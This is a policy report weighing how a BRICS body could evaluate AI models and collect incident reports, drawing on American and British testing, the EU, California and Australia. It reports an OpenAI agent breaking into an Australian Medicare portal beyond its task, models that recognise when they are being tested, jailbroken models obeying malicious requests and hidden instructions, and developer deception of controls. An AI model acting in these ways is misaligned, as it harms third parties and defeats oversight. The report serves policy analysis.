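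An invented example shows how this changes a text. The authors propose the sentence "People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models for under $200." A country whose companies publish such models asks to add "some" before "open-weight models", and the authors agree because the studies covered only six models. The same country asks to replace "can" with "can in rare cases", but the authors refuse because the safeguards were removed from five of the six. Another delegation objects to printing a price because prices change too quickly. After two hours, everyone accepts "People can remove the safeguards from some open-weight models at low cost." The new sentence is accurate, but a minister can no longer tell from it that a teenager could afford to do this.

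Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved word by word, but they can keep awkward findings out of it. A single government can block a sentence in the summary, but it can't remove the underlying finding from the full report. The charts that governments removed from a summary in 2014, which grouped countries' emissions by income, stayed in the full report.

### The same four questions for the AI panels

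Governments have less control over the UN panel's text. They appoint its members, but according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Its secretariat includes staff from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies, who support the scientific work but do not direct it. Because governments do not approve the findings, none has committed itself to them, and a country that dislikes them can ignore them.

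The Safety Report's writers are similarly free, but the UK government says it commissioned Bengio to chair the project, and the secretariat is inside UK AISI, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank that follows international negotiations. The same government could also decline to pay for another edition.

Neither arrangement guarantees independence from AI companies. The UN panel's members include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. They bring useful knowledge that few academics have, but they may have to assess evidence about their own employers. A BRICS body would need rules to protect its independence from both government editing and commercial interests.

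### A panel named by governments

If each BRICS government named three experts, the mechanism would have 33 members and could start quickly. This would be the most natural choice for a group that does nearly everything through governments. A ministry could name independent scientists, but it could also name its own officials and replace anyone who embarrassed it. Fixed terms and a rule against governments recalling their nominees would help. BRICS could also let someone else choose the experts from a longer list, as the UN Secretary-General did, although Ukraine's complaint about the Sberbank executive suggests this would not settle every dispute.

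How reports are approved would matter more than who appoints the experts. BRICS works by consensus, so its members might expect to approve each report before publication. Any of the eleven governments could then hold up a paragraph about one of its own country's companies. The climate panel's scientists write a long report that governments cannot edit, so a BRICS panel that published only an agreed summary would give its experts less freedom.

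The members could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the experts publish their own text and governments respond separately. They would also need to provide several years of funding at once. If contributions were voluntary and made yearly, a government that disliked a report could reduce its next one without formally blocking anything.

### A panel named by science academies

BRICS already has a forum of national science academies, which represent each country's leading scientists. In a joint statement, the BRICS Science Academies (2026) suggested a "BRICS AI Research and Innovation Network" to work on shared standards, ethical guidelines, training, pilot projects and the "benchmarking of AI tools", which is a form of model evaluation. The academies have ways of identifying good scientists and some practice in working together, though they did not offer to name experts for a separate body.

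Academies from eight members endorsed the statement, but those of Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. Academies from five partner countries also signed: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam. If the academies appointed the panel, three BRICS governments would need some other way to be represented, while some partner countries could join easily.

Some academies are more independent of their governments than others. Brazil's is a private non-profit association, whereas the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution that reports to China's cabinet and runs its own laboratories. Yi Zeng, China's adviser to the Safety Report, is a professor at one of the academy's institutes. An academy and a ministry might well name the same person in China, so letting academies choose the experts would make more difference in Brazil.

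The academies are also more interested in using AI than in its most extreme dangers. Their statement concentrates on materials and manufacturing, health, climate, farming and disasters. The Chinese academy went furthest on evaluation, calling for mechanisms that address "bias, reliability and local context", according to New Kerala (2026). That focus would suit testing whether a model trained mostly on X-rays of Europeans can detect tuberculosis in X-rays of Indians. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or computer attacks would require recruiting other specialists.

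Academies could publish more freely than a government panel if a majority could approve a report and the others could attach objections. But the academies endorsed their 2026 statement unanimously, and if unanimity became a habit, a single academy could again block a report. They would also have to disclose where the money came from, since many academies depend on the governments from which they would be trying to stay independent.

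### A group of national institutes

BRICS could instead copy the network and link public institutes that test models. Each government would hire and pay its own staff, so this design looks the least independent. But several institutes can hold the evidence and each may be able to publish on its own, a protection that a single panel lacks.

Suppose institutes in South Africa, Brazil and China test the same Chinese open-weight model. The South African and Brazilian teams find that it readily helps with bank fraud, and the Chinese team disputes their method. In a body that requires unanimity, the joint report might never appear. If every institute could release its own results, China could publish its objections but could not suppress the other two reports.

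The founding rules would have to protect that right, because governments are unlikely to add it after an embarrassing result. The rules could also require at least two institutes from outside a developer's home country to test each model. South Africa could still pressure its own institute to protect a trade deal, but Brazil would have to give in as well.

### Can a government judge its own companies?

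The main objection to any of these designs is that some BRICS governments have companies to protect. China wants its developers to sell abroad and has strong influence over its research institutions. Russia's state-owned Sberbank builds AI. An official who expects a harsh report to damage exports or their own career may soften it without being told to. South Africa has a milder conflict of interest, because the BRICS AI ecosystem that Ramaphosa endorsed would probably rely on some of the models that need testing.

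The same objection applies to the United States. Its institute belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business. NIST (2026) wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network while supporting sound measurement. A Chinese reader has good reason to wonder whether it would publish a bad result about an American model as readily as one about a Chinese model. The department's June order against Anthropic suggests that a government can be hard on its own companies, but the order was a political decision and does not show that the institute's scientists could publish against the government's wishes.

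Britain has a smaller AI industry but a similar conflict of interest. UK AISI is part of the science ministry, which wants AI companies to invest in the country, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. UK AISI also depends on developers' goodwill for early access to closed models, so it could lose access to the next one if it published a damaging report. The British and American institutes resemble a Chinese state institute on the four questions: the government employs the experts, the institute's management approves the text, the government pays, and officials could hold back a report.

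When officials interfere, a British or American scientist can resign and talk to a newspaper, and legislators can demand an explanation. Such challenges are far more dangerous in China, Russia or Iran. Brazil, India and South Africa also have opposition parties and critical newspapers, so the risk varies within BRICS as well as between BRICS and the network.

Rivalry can also be useful, because Chinese and American testers have strong reasons to look hard for flaws in each other's models. Each side will be tempted to exaggerate, so a third country needs the prompts, settings and model outputs to check the results. India might be especially good at this, because it uses technology from both countries without fully trusting either.

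## What an evaluator needs: access to models, staff and computing power

Testers can only report on models they can access. For access to closed models, a BRICS body in December 2026 would depend on American or Chinese companies and their governments. Money would be a smaller problem than access, at least at the start.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can measure | What stays hidden |
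|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | An ordinary account or paid connection | The model as customers meet it, safeguards included | What the model could do if someone got past the safeguards |
| Early access | The model before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Its full ability, and how much the safeguards hold back | The trained parameters (the "weights") and usually the training records |
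| Weights | The trained parameters, on the tester's own machines | All of the above, plus the effect of retraining and the model's internal workings | Training data and logs, unless the developer shares them |

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times for help with breaking into a mock hospital network. Through an ordinary account, the model refuses 90 times, fails eight times and succeeds twice. The tester cannot tell whether the model could have succeeded in the 90 cases it refused. The developer then supplies a version without safeguards, which succeeds 60 times out of 100, showing that the safeguards were blocking an ability the model had. A tester who also has the weights can retrain the model on a few hundred examples of compliant answers and see how long the refusals last. If they disappear within an afternoon, they would barely delay a criminal who had downloaded the model.

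Access to a model's weights also helps testers deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs of this than in earlier models. Testers who have the weights can look for the internal activity that accompanies this recognition and try to suppress it, while those with an ordinary account can only make the test more realistic.

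### Who gets early access

The American institute probably has the best access of any government tester. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Developers often give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet available to the public.

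President Trump created another route in June. Under his executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order creates no licensing requirement.

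The White House decided not to publish the detailed framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

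American developers are also less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks those commitments.

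UK AISI relies on developers' agreement and, until October, on the US government's tolerance. By contrast, the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register their models before they offer chatbots to the public, though its rules focus more on what a chatbot says, including about politics, than on hacking or weapons. China is the only BRICS member that already has both leading developers and legal power over them.

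### The auditors under the White House Accord

Six companies accepted another kind of outside check on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are to hire the outside auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews.

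This sounds similar to the external audits that Ramaphosa and Amodei both wanted. But Ramaphosa also wanted government authority, whereas the Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

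Companies also hire their own auditors in finance, but there the law sets out what the auditor must check, and investors can read the opinion. An AI auditor with no such legal duties could do careful work that nobody outside the company sees. If AI auditors do produce useful reports, BRICS governments could ask for copies before buying an American model. That would be a much cheaper way to learn about closed models than building a laboratory.

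### Testing a closed American model

A BRICS body that wanted to test GPT-6.2 Astra or one of Anthropic's Claude models would have to start with an ordinary account. Its staff could find out whether the model would help a Brazilian fraudster or give dangerous medical advice in Amharic, but not how well it hacks with its safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before using the models most capable of security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

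The companies' own rules would keep some of the team from using their models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia or Iran. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve organisations controlled by companies from such places, wherever the organisations are based. A tester in Pretoria could open an account, but might break the terms by sharing it with a colleague in Moscow. Lawyers would have to work out whether an intergovernmental body that includes those three countries could be a customer.

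A customer's access is also unreliable. Developers generally forbid attempts to get round their safeguards, which is what a safety tester does, so a developer could close the tester's account. It could also update the model between two rounds of testing. The June order covered Brazilians, Indians and South Africans as well as Chinese and Russians, so a future order could stop a BRICS evaluation halfway through.

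BRICS governments have some bargaining power as customers. India or Brazil could make deeper testing a condition of government contracts, and an American company might accept to win the business. The US government would probably resist. The American institute's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the institute's new name.

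### Testing a closed Chinese model

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported. A BRICS body would again start with only a customer's access, but the American restrictions on Chinese, Russian and Iranian staff would not apply. It could compare Alibaba's service abroad with its service in China, since a company may filter the two differently.

To go further, the body would need Alibaba to supply the model early or with its safeguards off. The Chinese government could encourage Alibaba to do this in a way that it could not with OpenAI. It has a reason to do so, because a good result from Indian and Brazilian testers would be more credible abroad than one from a laboratory in Shanghai. But a bad result would hurt exports and could expose weaknesses to Indian officials who already distrust Chinese technology.

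Early access to closed Chinese models would be the most distinctive thing a BRICS evaluator could offer, because the network's members have no comparable arrangement with Chinese companies. South Africa would need a written agreement, because if China could withdraw access after an embarrassing report, the evaluator would depend on foreign goodwill about as much as UK AISI does.

### Testing an open-weight Chinese model

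Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Once a BRICS body has downloaded the weights, Moonshot cannot change or withdraw that copy. Its testers can run the same questions hundreds of times, remove the safeguards themselves and publish a method that others can repeat on an identical model.

Such a body could check Moonshot's claim that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data cut its model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as reported by The Next Web. A tester with the weights could train the model on public hacking guides and measure how many of the lost 9.5 points it regained. If it regained most of them after a day's training, the precaution would stop casual misuse but not a determined criminal. A government would want to know that before letting a national bank use the model.

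The computing power is affordable. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). If K3.1 Pro is the same size and each parameter takes four bits, the weights would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each holding 141 gigabytes, has about 1.1 terabytes, so the testers would need two servers. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, running all 16 chips continuously would cost about $35,000 a month. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters and would fit on two chips. Retraining a model takes more memory than running tests on it, although testers can save much of that memory by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged.

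The serious drawback of downloading is that a public body gets the weights no earlier than everyone else, and by then nobody can recall them. Z.ai partly avoided this problem in August 2026. It judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. A BRICS body could ask to be one of those partners next time, which would be a smaller request than access to a closed model.

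### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what people measure. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models on a general index. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. The estimated gap is wider for hacking. UK AISI estimated four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October.

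Open-weight models usually lag further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or concentrated on the skills that well-known tests measure.

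By DeepSeek's own figures, its open-weight Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched American models that were two months old. The American institute tested it on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). DeepSeek almost tied with the best American model in mathematics, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

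The institute combined these results with a method from school examinations. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The institute then expressed ability in points, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, a 460-point gap that makes DeepSeek's odds of success about 14 times lower. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, the formula gives DeepSeek roughly a 7% chance. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference on the hardest tasks, even when the models perform similarly on easy ones.

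A BRICS body limited to open-weight models would be a poor source of early warnings, because somebody else would usually discover a new danger first in a closed model, and the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. But the body would test each danger when it became available to anyone with a few servers. Open-weight models are already capable enough to warrant testing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

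The lag between closed and open-weight models could even help with planning. If American or British testers report in January that a closed model can break into a power company's network, BRICS engineers can expect an open-weight model to do the same before the end of the year. They would have several months to write the test and warn the power companies.

### Evaluators already at work in BRICS countries

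China has the most to build on. Its AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as the counterpart to foreign safety institutes, links existing organisations rather than running one large laboratory. These include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body.

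In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published tests of Chinese and foreign models for hacking, persuasion, deception, self-copying and help with biological and chemical weapons. No model crossed the testers' "red lines", but most crossed a lower warning line on persuasion. So China's engineers can already do the sort of work Ramaphosa described. But the Shanghai laboratory also develops its own models.

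India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It has a central hub that works with universities and other partners, and its early projects focused on subjects such as bias, privacy and deepfake detection. The government's original five-year budget for safe and trusted AI, which covers more than the institute, was about 200 million rupees ($2.4 million). That would pay for useful research on Indian languages but not for regular testing of the most capable models.

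The other members have smaller pieces:

- **Russia:** The Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming has run a research centre on trustworthy AI since 2021.
- **United Arab Emirates:** Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped to write Do-Not-Answer, a public set of 939 requests that a responsible model should refuse, and later an Arabic counterpart.
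- **Brazil:** The data protection authority temporarily stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts in 2024. It is a regulator with legal powers over data, and testing advanced models is not its job.
- **South Africa:** The country entered 2026 without a government institute for testing advanced models. The University of Cape Town hosts a research hub on AI safety in Africa.

South Africa is therefore proposing a service it could not yet supply itself. It could contribute language specialists and realistic local tests, as Kenya did in the network of AI safety institutes. But it would need to hire or train engineers before it could check a Chinese team's hacking results.

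The American institute is influential despite its small budget. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Eleven BRICS governments could match that by paying less than $1 million each. But the American institute's influence comes largely from its access to companies, which BRICS could not get just by matching its budget.

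The institute's troubles also show how vulnerable an evaluator with a small budget is. In April it hired and fired a director within days, the next director left after a few months, and staff reportedly began answering informally to the White House. The institute also stopped publishing its reports on models, and Congress began asking why in August. NIST has since listed some new work, including draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

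### American tests of Chinese models

The American institute's evaluations of Chinese models are the best evidence of how one bloc receives another's tests. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hidden instructions to abandon the user's task. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

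Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "American AI dominates" when he announced these results and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which made it easy to dismiss the engineers' work as advertising. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the comparison left out DeepSeek's latest model, V3.2, though it had only just come out. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford objected that the institute presented the models as a security threat despite finding no malicious code, backdoors or data theft.

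Hartford's objection is a fair criticism of the press release but less fair as a criticism of the tests. A model that obeys hidden instructions endangers its users even if its makers never intended harm. But that danger comes from weak safeguards rather than the model's country of origin, a distinction that a neutral evaluator would probably have made. A South African company could partly fix the problem by adding its own safeguards.

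The later evaluations are more balanced. In 2025 the institute reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. It chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. It also judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

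In July 2026, British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step mock attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

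The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the comparison of ability looks reasonable. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few tests, and they called their results preliminary. Two of the world's best-connected institutes could do less testing when they depended on another country's developer.

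The Chinese government's best-known complaint that summer concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American officials had accused Moonshot of it, and China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the charge, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Test results released during such a dispute will look like part of it, however carefully the engineers worked.

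The institute's choice of what to publish is harder to defend than its methods. It has tested many American models before release, but all the evaluations of individual models it has published since 2025 are of Chinese ones, with American models included for comparison. Readers can learn in detail how DeepSeek's safeguards fail, but not what the institute found wrong with an unreleased American model. A BRICS evaluator could run the same tests on Chinese and American models and publish the full results, though it would have to mark clearly which American results came from an ordinary user account.

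## Incident reporting, graded safeguards and investment in national AI capacity

Ramaphosa's four accompanying measures concern what companies and governments should do about the capabilities an evaluator finds in a model. Neither the UN panel nor the network of AI safety institutes carries out any of these measures, though the panel can review evidence on whether such measures work, and the network's test methods could help set thresholds. The EU and California already have laws on incident reporting and safeguards, but neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

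### What counts as a serious incident

Most existing definitions of an AI incident depend on harm. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. It calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly have caused such harm but did not. The EU's AI Act uses "serious incident" only for graver cases, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

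California's definition is narrower still. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers who train models with very large amounts of computing power. Most of the "critical safety incidents" it covers involve death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A California Assembly analysis lists some ways a model could cause this, including acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

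California decided that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell below this threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A high threshold does keep the number of reports manageable. OpenAI found the Australian breach in a review of "billions" of agent runs. If there were two billion, and an agent tried something forbidden in one run in a million, a rule covering every attempt would produce 2,000 reports. A reasonable compromise would be to require a report whenever an agent gets into an outsider's system without permission, even if it does no damage, because the outsider has a security hole to fix. Developers could summarise failed attempts every few months.

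### How a reporting scheme could work

Suppose a Chinese company's agent, working for a Brazilian travel firm, breaks into an Indian hospital's booking system. The travel firm sees only a finished task, and the hospital notices nothing. The developer finds the break-in while reviewing its logs. A BRICS scheme could then have four steps:

1. Within 24 hours, the developer tells contact offices in China and India which system the agent entered, when, and how to close the gap.
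2. The Indian office warns the hospital the same day and asks it to keep its own logs.
3. Within 15 days, the developer sends India a fuller account, including the agent's instructions, its safeguards and whether it did the same thing elsewhere.
4. Once the hospital has closed the gap, India sends the other members a summary without patients' names or attack code. The evaluator uses it to write a test for other models.

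In aviation, one of Ramaphosa's comparisons, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated it may send representatives. Under the same rule, India would lead the investigation in the hospital case, with Chinese and Brazilian experts taking part.

### The existing schemes

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
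|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Anyone who uses its form | Whoever collects the forms | No deadline | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The duty is law, but the deadlines are in a voluntary code |
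| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Law |
| Australia's plan | AI companies | The Australian government | "Rapidly" | The government plans a bill for 2027 |

The OECD published its reporting framework in February 2025 so that reports from different countries would be comparable. The form has 29 items, seven of them compulsory, including the harm, its severity and the AI system involved. It would suit a BRICS scheme well, and BRICS could copy it without joining the OECD. The OECD also runs a monitor that, according to the AI Incident Database, gathers cases from news reports, so it cannot pick up incidents that companies keep to themselves.

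None of the schemes in force requires a developer to warn a foreign victim. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services will send a summary to the legislature and the governor, but this is unlikely to help a hospital in India. SB 53 also says the state may designate federal reporting rules as equivalent to its own if they are at least as strict, so that companies do not have to report twice. BRICS members could recognise each other's rules in the same way.

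### The Australian Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

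OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. It wrote that the model had used a public page to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information.

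The email about the Medicare breach went to an address for the public to report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived, which was three months after the hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the hack in a UN speech and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

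The existing schemes would have made little difference:

- **OECD:** OpenAI would have had no duty to report. The agent's intrusion would probably have counted as a hazard, or as an incident with minor harm.
- **EU:** If the breach had qualified as a serious one under the code of practice, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August. But the AI Act mainly covers models that developers offer in the EU, so an internal agent might not have qualified. The report would have gone to Brussels, not Canberra.
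- **California:** Nobody died and the damage was small, so the breach almost certainly fell below the threshold. If it had counted, the deadline would have been 27 August, and the report would have gone to California.

A legal deadline could have cut most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. To shorten that earlier period, developers would have to monitor their agents during training and testing. OpenAI itself asked California to require such monitoring, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*. The nine-day delay inside the Australian government was a simpler problem that a contact office staffed at all hours would have solved. Every BRICS member could set up such an office without waiting for the others.

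OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that notification was still voluntary (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). Albanese announced in November that reporting would become mandatory. His government accepted a more cautious recommendation, that officials "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The recommendation has no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

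Australia also plans a regulator that could fine companies for reporting late or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The country's AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the network, would carry out the checks. The plan resembles Ramaphosa's package of testing, reporting and government authority, but it is based on one country's law.

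### Would a BRICS scheme have reached OpenAI?

Australia is not in BRICS, so a scheme for members alone would not have covered the Medicare breach. If the portal had belonged to South Africa's government, BRICS still could not have ordered OpenAI to report the breach. South African law requires organisations to report breaches of personal information, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed any. To require a report, South Africa would have needed a new law on AI incidents, with penalties for companies that do business there.

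Such a law would be more effective if several members passed the same one. OpenAI could perhaps ignore South Africa, but it has many users in India and Brazil and would not want to lose them. China, Russia and Iran could add little pressure because OpenAI does not offer its services there. A company might also hesitate to describe a working attack to a body that includes their governments. The rules should let the company report to the affected country first and send the other members a summary once the vulnerability is fixed.

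BRICS could do more about incidents involving Chinese developers. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents to its own authorities within hours. If China promised to pass on reports of incidents that affected other members, India or South Africa would get information that no existing scheme gives them. It is uncertain whether China would keep that promise after an embarrassing incident. Requiring developers to tell affected countries directly would be safer than relying on Chinese officials to forward the reports.

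### Capability thresholds

Ramaphosa's call for stronger safeguards as capability increases resembles rules that the leading companies have already set for themselves. Under these rules, a developer must take certain precautions once its model reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier. Models with "Critical" capability, which could create new ways of causing such harm, also need safeguards during development. Anthropic applied stricter security to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons.

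A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A common legal threshold would remove that justification, at least among companies under the same law.

SB 53 takes a middle course. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, as another California Assembly analysis explains, but they decide what is in it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as trusting companies to design the safeguards while public bodies verify their claims, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Verification is the weak part. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers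 and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026 an outside group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

California may go further. In November, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also mentions a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

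Most legal thresholds use computing power as a stand-in for capability, because a developer can calculate it before running a single safety test. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of calculations in training, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion pieces of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, so its strictest rules would apply. California's threshold is 10²⁶, so SB 53 would not. Neither number shows whether the model can break into a power company's network, and better training methods can produce a more dangerous model from the same amount of computing. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" rules, according to Xinhua's *California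 enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

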